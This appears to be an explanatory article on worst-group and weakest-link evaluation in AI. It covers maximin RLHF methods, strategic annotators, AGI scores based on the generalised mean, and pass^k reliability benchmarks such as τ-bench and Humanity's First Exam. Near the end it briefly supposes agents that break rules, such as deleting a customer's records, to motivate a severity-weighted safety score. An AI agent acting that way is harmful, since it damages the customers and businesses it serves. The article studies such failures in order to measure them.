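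Pooled comparisons can favour the majority even more than the average does. If the majority valued Y at 0.95, Y's average would be 0.905, slightly higher than X's. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, 90% of the comparisons still favour X, and the reward model still scores X higher, because the comparisons don't record how slight the majority's preference is.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

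MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups from the annotators' choices and then trains the language model for the worst-off group:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts all of that annotator's choices together.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of its own annotators, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
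4. It calculates the average reward that each group gets from the language model's current answers, and picks the group with the lowest.
5. It updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and returns to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to find hidden groups in data. Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so the algorithm assigns the annotator to the first model's group. The data must show which choices came from the same person, but need not include that person's age, sex or nationality.

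At each update, the worst-off group gets all the weight, as in the early version of group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. *MPO* (2025) uses the identity that underlies group DRO to show that this objective generalises methods that maximise a fixed weighted sum of rewards.

### Tests with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With one reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed long. With MaxMin-RLHF, they became both positive and short. The two groups' preferences barely conflicted, since a review can easily be both.

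The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite tastes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer, for example, answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. For each pair, the algorithm sorted 60 annotators into two groups, and by the fourth round it had placed all of them correctly.

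A single reward model quickly stopped representing the minority's preferences as the groups became unequal in size. With equal numbers of annotators who wanted simple and expert answers, it correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. With twice as many who wanted simple answers, its accuracy for those who wanted expert answers fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. With ten times as many, it fell to 42.0%.

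The researchers then trained language models with these rewards and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new model won. In the 10:1 column, the first group in each pair is the majority.

| Group's preference | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
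| Expert answers | 52.0 | 45.1 | 60.0 |
| Concise answers | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Very informative answers | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Friendly, funny answers | 55.9 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| Unfriendly answers | 52.6 | 45.0 | 55.6 |

Compared with the 10:1 models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points. However, it seems to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of each group, so the equal-groups column is a fairer comparison. By that comparison, the gains were 2 to 8 points for the second group in each pair and 1 to 2 points for the first. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all six are in the same direction.

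Every MaxMin-RLHF win rate is above 50%, so the model improved for both groups in each pair even though the groups had asked for opposite things. The results therefore give little idea of what a majority would lose in a real conflict, like the one between X and Y.

MaxMin-RLHF also works less well when few annotators come from the minority, according to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025). The minority's reward model then has little data to learn from, so its scores are inaccurate, and the language model may learn to raise the wrong score. The paper proposes learning the traits the groups share from everyone's data. If they share none, this method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

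### Worst-group training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO directly to the comparisons. The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimisation but is unrelated to it.

It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a reward model first. The loss on each comparison is

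−ln σ(β × h),

where h is the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69, and falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

Like group DRO, the method weights groups by their losses, but it also corrects for group size so that a group with few comparisons isn't at a disadvantage. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, as it is when only the last layer of a language model is trained.

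Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method includes the user's group in the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. The worst-case objective then determines only how much training effort each group gets, and the groups don't have to share one compromise answer.

Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The prompt named the country, and the preferred answer was the one most people there had chosen. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which is less prone to overfitting. Over five runs, worst-group training had a lower maximum loss and a higher minimum accuracy across countries than ordinary training with the same loss function, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The model was already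 doing worse on the two countries that gained weight in training before preference training began.

These groups are whole countries. If 55% of a country's respondents choose one answer and 45% choose another, training treats the first answer as the preference of everyone in that country. A model can therefore do well even for the country it serves worst while ignoring large minorities within every country.

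In simulations with two groups, the method did clearly better when one group's preferences were harder to learn. When the groups differed only in size, weighting them by size did nearly as well. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are balanced and their preferences are similarly hard to learn.

### Small groups and groups that nothing pleases

Because maximin ignores the size of a group, a single user could in principle decide the model's answer for a million others. Harsanyi made the same objection to Rawls. In MaxMin-RLHF the number of groups limits the problem, since with only two groups a very small minority probably won't get its own reward model. But that protects the majority by hiding the minority inside a larger group. Setting a minimum group size, as Hashimoto and colleagues do, at least makes explicit which groups are too small to count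 separately.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives the worst group's loss a weight of χ and the average loss a weight of 1 − χ. Given the values of X and Y, this rule picks Y when χ is above 0.38. With χ at 0.5, it would pick Y even if the minority were one in a million. But it limits how much everyone else can lose. If Y were worth only 0.4 to the majority, pure maximin would still pick Y, while the compromise with χ at 0.5 would pick X.

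A group that dislikes every answer causes a different problem. If it values X at 0.10 and Y at 0.11, it is always the worst-off group, so maximin gives everyone Y because of a difference of 0.01. As with the blocked maze, using regret helps, because this group's regret never exceeds 0.01. The shortfall in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is a form of regret, although MaxMin-RLHF trains on plain reward. In the original example, Y is still better than X under minimax regret, because Y's largest regret is 0.4 and X's is 0.5. Giving X four times in nine and Y otherwise does better than either alone, with an expected regret of 0.22 for both groups.

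### Rewards that different groups can't compare

Maximin needs different groups' rewards to be on comparable scales, which preference data don't supply. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 1 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts, and no number of comparisons could determine which rewards are right. But if the minority's values for X and Y were 1 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 0.5, the lowest values would be 1.0 for X and 0.6 for Y, and maximin would choose X instead of Y.

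Measuring each group's reward relative to the starting model, or using regret, removes the arbitrary constant, but the units still differ between groups. A group that picks its favourite answer 99% of the time has a reward gap of 4.6 between the two answers, while a group that picks its favourite 73% of the time has a gap of 1.0. The first group may care more, or its members may be more consistent.

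Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids the arbitrary constant by comparing losses, but a group whose members disagree can then seem badly served even when the model can do no better. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on a question, the average DPO loss can't fall below 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a 95 to 5 split. DoReMi's excess loss addresses the same problem for noisy text.

### Gaining influence by exaggerating

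If the least satisfied group gets the most weight, people have a reason to seem less satisfied than they are. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. Their example has two annotators and two answers:

| Answer | Annotator 1, true value | Annotator 1, claimed value | Annotator 2, true value | Lowest if both are honest | Lowest after the false claim |
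|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are honest, maximin chooses A. If annotator 1 claims that A is worthless, maximin chooses B, so annotator 1 gains 0.25 and annotator 2 loses 0.125. A majority can also gain by lying. In the example with X and Y, the majority could get X by claiming that Y is worth less than 0 to it.

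Methods that maximize average welfare can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest annotator can reduce the average welfare produced by an existing method almost to zero. They also prove that, with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting. If a rule chooses among three or more options and never rewards lying, it must always follow one fixed voter. When that voter disagrees with everyone else, the others get a poor result. Choosing the voter at random doesn't improve the bound.

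Their own method estimates each annotator's reward for each feature of an answer and takes the median across annotators. If three annotators value a feature at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 even if the third annotator claims 9. Annotators still have a small incentive to lie when data are limited, but it shrinks as each makes more comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the model can vary the features independently. The median also ignores a small minority whose strong preferences are sincere, so using it to deter lying removes most of the protection that maximin was meant to provide.

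*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly chosen person, as its main example of a rule that never rewards lying. Random dictatorship would choose X 90% of the time and Y 10%, which is worth 0.96 to the majority and 0.05 to the minority. Another option is to pay people for truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

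These results show only that annotators can benefit from lying, which doesn't establish that they actually lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but many may never learn how that works. The risk of lying is probably higher when an organised group of users knows that its complaints affect training.

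### Separate answers for separate users

Two separate models would avoid the conflict between X and Y. The majority would get X, worth 1.0, and the minority would get Y, worth 0.5, so the average would be 0.95 and the minimum 0.5. This at least matches the best single answer on both measures. As with Agent57's separate networks, specialisation raises the minimum without requiring one broadly competent model.

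A developer doesn't need a complete model for every group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalised reward models and related methods that adapt to a user or group from very little information. Datasets such as PRISM support this work by recording which user gave each judgment. But personalisation can't settle questions where one answer must apply to everyone, such as the wording of a public notice or a rule about which requests the model refuses, so maximin is most useful there.

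Personalisation is part of the field of pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people with different values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three objectives. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it would offer both X and Y. A steerable model gives the answer that suits a specified group. A distributional model matches the spread of views in a population, so it would answer X 90% of the time, as random dictatorship would. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have trained models to match such a distribution. All three objectives differ from maximin, which selects the single answer that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

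The taxonomy also covers whose judgments define success, which may be those of the whole population, a country or a subgroup. This matters for maximin because the lowest score depends on how the developer defines the groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that alignment outcomes changed with the choice of raters, the rating scale and the method of combining conflicting ratings.

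Some apparent disagreement among annotators may not reflect stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness judgment on 18.6% of prompts. An algorithm that groups annotators by their choices could put these annotators in their own group, and maximin might then train the model to satisfy preferences that nobody consistently holds.

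## Measuring general intelligence by the weakest ability

Unlike groups of users, whose preference data share no common scale, an AI system's abilities can be compared with one another by testing each against human performance. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used such tests to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their score averages ten abilities, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 58%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that this average hides a complete lack of long-term memory, and proposed a stricter formula under which GPT-5 scores 24%.

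### Ten abilities and one average

The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills. Each of the ten counts for 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for associations, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The paper specifies tasks but no fixed dataset, and anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge how many points it has earned.

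The table gives each result as a percentage of the full marks for that ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
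| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 58 |

The paper also gives GPT-5's total as 57%, because the detailed scores for working memory add up to 40% instead of 50%.

Researchers call an uneven profile like this "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that their own total could be misleading. An AI could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly criticizes equal weights, which give a system 9 points for scoring 90% on speed even if it can't remember anything between sessions.

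*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten abilities in advance prevents a system from passing by doing very well on a favourable subset. But it also notes that breadth here means coverage of the ten abilities, which is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

### Between the average and the minimum

Fourati's formula uses the generalised mean. For a set of scores s and an exponent p, this is

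M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Low scores count more as p decreases. System A from the first section, with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, has a mean of 76, a geometric mean of 64, a harmonic mean of 49 and a minimum of 20. System B, with 70 on every task, gets 70 on all four measures.

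Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1:

integrated score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| | Mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic (p = −1) | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati rejects the pure minimum because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of 0, so the minimum would show no progress between them, although GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities. The harmonic mean has nearly the same problem here.

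The argument for penalising uneven abilities comes partly from psychology. People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, and Fourati takes this as a sign that the abilities reinforce one another. But the correlation could also come from a common cause, such as education or health, so it doesn't establish that one missing ability should cancel out the rest.

### What to do with a zero

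If any score is zero, the product of the scores is zero, and so is the geometric mean. Fourati therefore replaces any score below a small floor with the floor itself, which he sets at one millionth. GPT-5's nine other scores, written as fractions, multiply to 0.00907, so its geometric mean is

(0.00907 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157, or about 16%.

With a floor of one hundredth, the same calculation gives 39%. The table shows how the choice affects each of GPT-5's scores.

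| Floor | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| One millionth | 16% | 0.001% | 24% |
| One hundredth | 39% | 9% | 36% |

Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. By that standard, one millionth is far too low. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the smallest result above zero is 10% of an ability. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its mean would have risen from 58% to 59%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 16% to 50%. Perfect scores on the other nine abilities, with memory storage still at zero, would have raised the geometric mean only to 25%, so a developer trying to raise it would gain more from adding a memory that barely worked.

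The integrated score is steadier because half of its range uses positive exponents, for which a zero has only a limited effect. A floor of one hundredth also raises GPT-4's integrated score, from 7% to about 12%, so GPT-5 still scores about three times as high. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the higher floor would make the numbers much less similar, and there is no reason why the percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of general intelligence.

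The same problem recurs within each ability. GPT-4 got full marks on four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero on the fifth, culture, so its mean for that ability is 80% but its geometric mean is 6%. Fourati finds similar drops in several of GPT-5's abilities and concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. However, dividing abilities more finely makes it easier to find a zero in anyone's profile. A deaf adult with perfect scores on everything except auditory processing would have a mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 25%, which is not a sensible measure of that person's general intelligence.

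### Uneven results in later models

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relies on the 2025 scores. The 58% therefore describes a model more than a year old and does not measure the level of current systems.

Fourati also applied his formula to 17 benchmarks that Google used in late 2025 to compare its Gemini models with GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model scored zero on any of them, so the floor makes no difference. The figures below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

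| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| Geometric mean | 67.3% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 36.2% |
| Lowest benchmark | 23.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

GPT-5.1 has a higher mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower geometric mean, largely because it scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2% on that test. Gemini 3 Pro leads on all three measures. Its mean is 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and its geometric mean is 31 points higher, so much of its improvement came on benchmarks where the older model was weak.

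Every model's lowest score was on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. These low scores reflect the difficulty of the problems more than a missing ability, since most educated adults would presumably solve few of them. Fourati gives Gemini 3 Pro an integrated score of 67%, but this isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%. None of the 17 benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, and leaving out a weak ability raises any score of this kind.

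### Testing the weakest-link claim

These formulas assume that a weak ability holds back the others. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CrossEval, a benchmark the researchers first released in 2024. It covers seven abilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools and working with long texts. It also covers seven pairs of these abilities, with tasks that need both. For example, answering a question about a chart takes image recognition and reasoning. Each ability and each pair has 100 prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers using examples that human experts had marked, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 1 to 100.

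They then found 58 cases, from 17 models, where a model's scores on the two separate abilities differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of them, the score on the combined tasks was lower than both separate scores. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the lower one. The table gives three examples.

| Model | Stronger ability | Weaker ability | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Coding, 61.6 | Reasoning, 56.8 | 58.1 |
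| Llama 3.1 405B | Coding, 69.2 | Tool use, 47.9 | 52.2 |
| Reka Core | Spanish, 73.8 | Image recognition, 56.9 | 54.7 |

The result fits the claim, but it is weaker evidence than the counts suggest. If the weaker ability alone set the limit, combined scores should be about equal to it, yet most were lower. The combined tasks may simply have been harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal, but the average score was 65.7 on separate abilities and 58.7 on combined ones. A model that scores 70 and 66 on two abilities would score 61 on combined tasks that are 7 points harder, even if those tasks depend equally on both abilities. The results also depended on the judge, with combined scores clustering slightly below the weaker ability when GPT-4o graded the answers and slightly above it when Claude did.

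Another possible reason is that a task with two steps can fail at either one. If a model reads charts correctly 50% of the time and reasons correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get both right 45% of the time. Ten more points on reading charts would raise this to 54%, while ten more on reasoning would raise it only to 50%. Improving the weaker ability helps more, but improving the stronger one still helps, so the success rate behaves more like a geometric mean of the two abilities than like their minimum.

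Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve one ability at a time. For each ability, such as reasoning, they had GPT-4o write and revise a list of instructions over 100 rounds, then gave the model those instructions with every prompt. For Claude 3 Haiku, the reasoning instructions raised reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered image recognition, its weaker ability, by 1.0. Its score on tasks that needed both fell by 3.5. The image instructions raised image recognition by 3.7 points and lowered reasoning by 1.4, and the combined score rose by 4.6. Across two models, one ability rose and the other fell in ten cases. In nine of them, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

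This is better evidence, because it compares a model with itself on the same tasks. But image recognition was the weaker ability in every pair that included it, and it also has to come first, since good reasoning about a misread chart is of little use. For those pairs, the experiment can't show whether image recognition limited performance because it was weaker or because it came first. With only 100 prompts per score, some of the smaller changes may be noise.

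CrossEval's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence is narrower. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested questions that require a model to combine facts from different places in a long text. Models find facts more easily in some parts than in others. When the facts were in two different parts, accuracy was usually between the accuracy for the worse part and the average for the two. This again favours a rule between the mean and the minimum, although it concerns positions in a text rather than separate abilities.

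### Uneven but useful

A system's weakest ability limits it only on tasks that need that ability. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% at understanding screens but 80.2% on τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents that use tools. A company that wants an agent to answer customers through a text interface can ignore the screen score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that usefulness and generality are different. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and they don't offer their score as a prediction of economic value.

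Tools can also compensate for a missing ability. A developer can make up for poor memory storage by putting a whole project's files into the model's prompt, and for unreliable recall of facts by letting the model search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Long prompts require a lot of computation and, in their view, fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. A search tool can find facts but doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

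This objection is convincing for a job that lasts months, but less so for one that fits in a single session. People also rely on notebooks and calendars, and employers seldom test how much they can remember without them. But a tool helps only to the extent that the model can use it. In CrossEval, tool use was the weakest ability of all three Llama models tested, so giving them a tool would have replaced one weakness with another. The 80.2% on τ²-bench suggests that this is less of a problem for newer models, though the two tests are different.

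Counting the tools affects a score much more under a strict formula than under an average. Suppose a file of notes raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%, the improvement Fourati uses to illustrate a future model. The mean would rise by 3 points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise by 39 points, to 55%. Anyone reporting such a score therefore needs to state whether it describes the model alone or with its tools. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, *A Definition of AGI* leaves a similar question open by not specifying whether a system may depend on prompting to show an ability.

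## Counting a task as passed only when every attempt succeeds

Two systems can both score 90% on a test of the same ability in different ways. System C always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always misses the rest. System D has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. An evaluator can tell them apart only by running each question more than once.

| | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) |
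|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System D | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Pass@1 is the average success rate on one attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. When a shop's agent handles the same kind of refund thousands of times, pass^k is more suitable because every failure reaches a customer.

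### Customer service, eight times over

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and can look up or change records in a shop's or an airline's database. It has to follow a written policy, such as allowing customers to exchange an order only after delivery. The agent passes if its replies contain the required information and the database ends in the one correct state.

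The task and the database stay the same on every attempt, and only the wording of the conversation varies. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

To estimate pass^k for a task, Yao and colleagues run it n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

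C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 5/15, or one third, while pass@4 is 1.

An ambiguous task can make a reliable agent seem unreliable, because the simulated customer may ask for different things on different attempts. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with an earlier model and checked the tasks with low success rates. Some faults evidently remained, since *SEATauBench* (2026) uses later versions of the retail and airline tasks that include several corrections. The 2024 figures may therefore understate GPT-4o's reliability.

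### Sixteen correct answers for each family

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to much easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark it launched on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

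The main measure is family pass^4. Faisal reports that a family passes only if all four attempts at each of its four prompts are correct, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. If they used Yao and colleagues' formula, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would reduce its credit by two thirds.

The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, which requires only occasional success, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on family pass^4 with 92.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. Across the 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

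With 136 families, a score near 92% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

### Scattered or concentrated errors

A model that has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 88.5% of the time and sixteen in a row 61.4% of the time. Even at 98% per answer, it would pass 72.4% of families of sixteen. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in fewer families.

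Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. It got 97.8% of single attempts right, so it averaged 0.35 wrong answers per family of sixteen attempts. But only 7.6% of families contained any wrong answers, so failed families averaged about 4.6. If the errors had been scattered at random, that average would have been about 1.2. It is unclear from these averages whether one variant in a failed family goes wrong nearly every time or all four go wrong occasionally.

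Agents show the same pattern on harder tasks. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use several tools in turn to change records in real products, and gives no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of single attempts. The table compares three results with those expected if errors were independent and every task were equally difficult.

| Model and benchmark | Successes needed | One attempt | All attempts, independent errors | All attempts, reported |
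|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61% | 2% | 25% |
| Kimi-K3, *E-Bench* | 3 | 73.8% | 40.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Humanity's First Exam | 16 | 97.8% | 70.1% | 92.4% |

If a system always passed or always failed each task or family, as System C does, its score in the last column would equal its single-attempt score. All three models fall between the two extremes. Kimi-K3 passed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts. It passed 59% of all tasks every time, failed 12% every time, and had mixed results on the other 29%. It needs a new ability, or perhaps a corrected test, to pass the tasks it always failed, and more consistency to pass the mixed ones every time.

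On Humanity's First Exam, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Visual mistakes made up such a large share partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but wrong answers were also at least about twice as common per image prompt as per text prompt.

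### How the exam's questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues started from elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new seed prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models, which they used in May and June 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable, and that a leading model would look absurd if it failed.

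This filter can keep a prompt even if every model usually answers it correctly. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly on each attempt, at least one of their 20 attempts would still fail 46% of the time. But the filter does remove prompts that the whole panel found easy, so people can probably rely on Astra for more than 92.4% of all elementary questions.

The floor that the exam measures also depends on those five models. The seeds include only weaknesses that at least one of them had, so the exam could miss a fault that appears only in later models. The seeds overrepresent weaknesses peculiar to the five, which could put those models and their close relatives at a disadvantage. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding these would keep the exam difficult, but scores on different versions wouldn't be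 directly comparable.

For people, the researchers selected in the opposite direction, requiring at least three of four human raters to answer each seed correctly. Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, below Astra's 97.8% on the full set. If errors were independent, someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would have only a 21% chance of getting all sixteen right, although people who remember their earlier answers aren't making independent attempts. The exam is good evidence that models fail unexpectedly on simple questions, but weaker evidence that people are more reliable on them.

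### Severity, long tasks and everyday use

Pass^k treats every failure alike. An agent that formats a date wrongly and one that deletes a customer's records both fail once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure harm separately. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when that happens)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. This score is also an average. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures would hide rare but catastrophic failures.

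Humanity's First Exam also leaves out work with several steps. Each prompt needs one reply, so that the results reflect the model rather than its tools. Rojas points out that small error rates can compound in longer work. At a 97% success rate per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under half. That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so it can be too pessimistic.

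The score also doesn't reflect how often people need each task. Every task family counts equally, whether it involves simple arithmetic or the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam was based on social media posts that favoured ridiculous-looking mistakes, which are not necessarily the most common or serious ones.

Pass^k takes the worst case over attempts but the average over tasks, so high scores on some tasks can still offset low scores on others. The exam has only two families for causal and counterfactual reasoning, and a model that failed both every time would lose 1.5 points. Worst-task accuracy or the lowest of a system's ability scores would reveal such a failure.

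### Reliability measurements of agents

Pass^k can reveal differences between agents that score similarly on pass@k. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that models' success rates on APIFlow-Bench span 44 points when all five attempts must succeed, but only 7 points when one success in five is enough. Pass^k can also shrink the gap between models. In *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3 leads GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points when one success in three is enough, but by only 1.2 when all three attempts must succeed.

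IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's own result for Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if Astra got the remaining questions wrong on every attempt, and about 91% if all the questions were equally hard.

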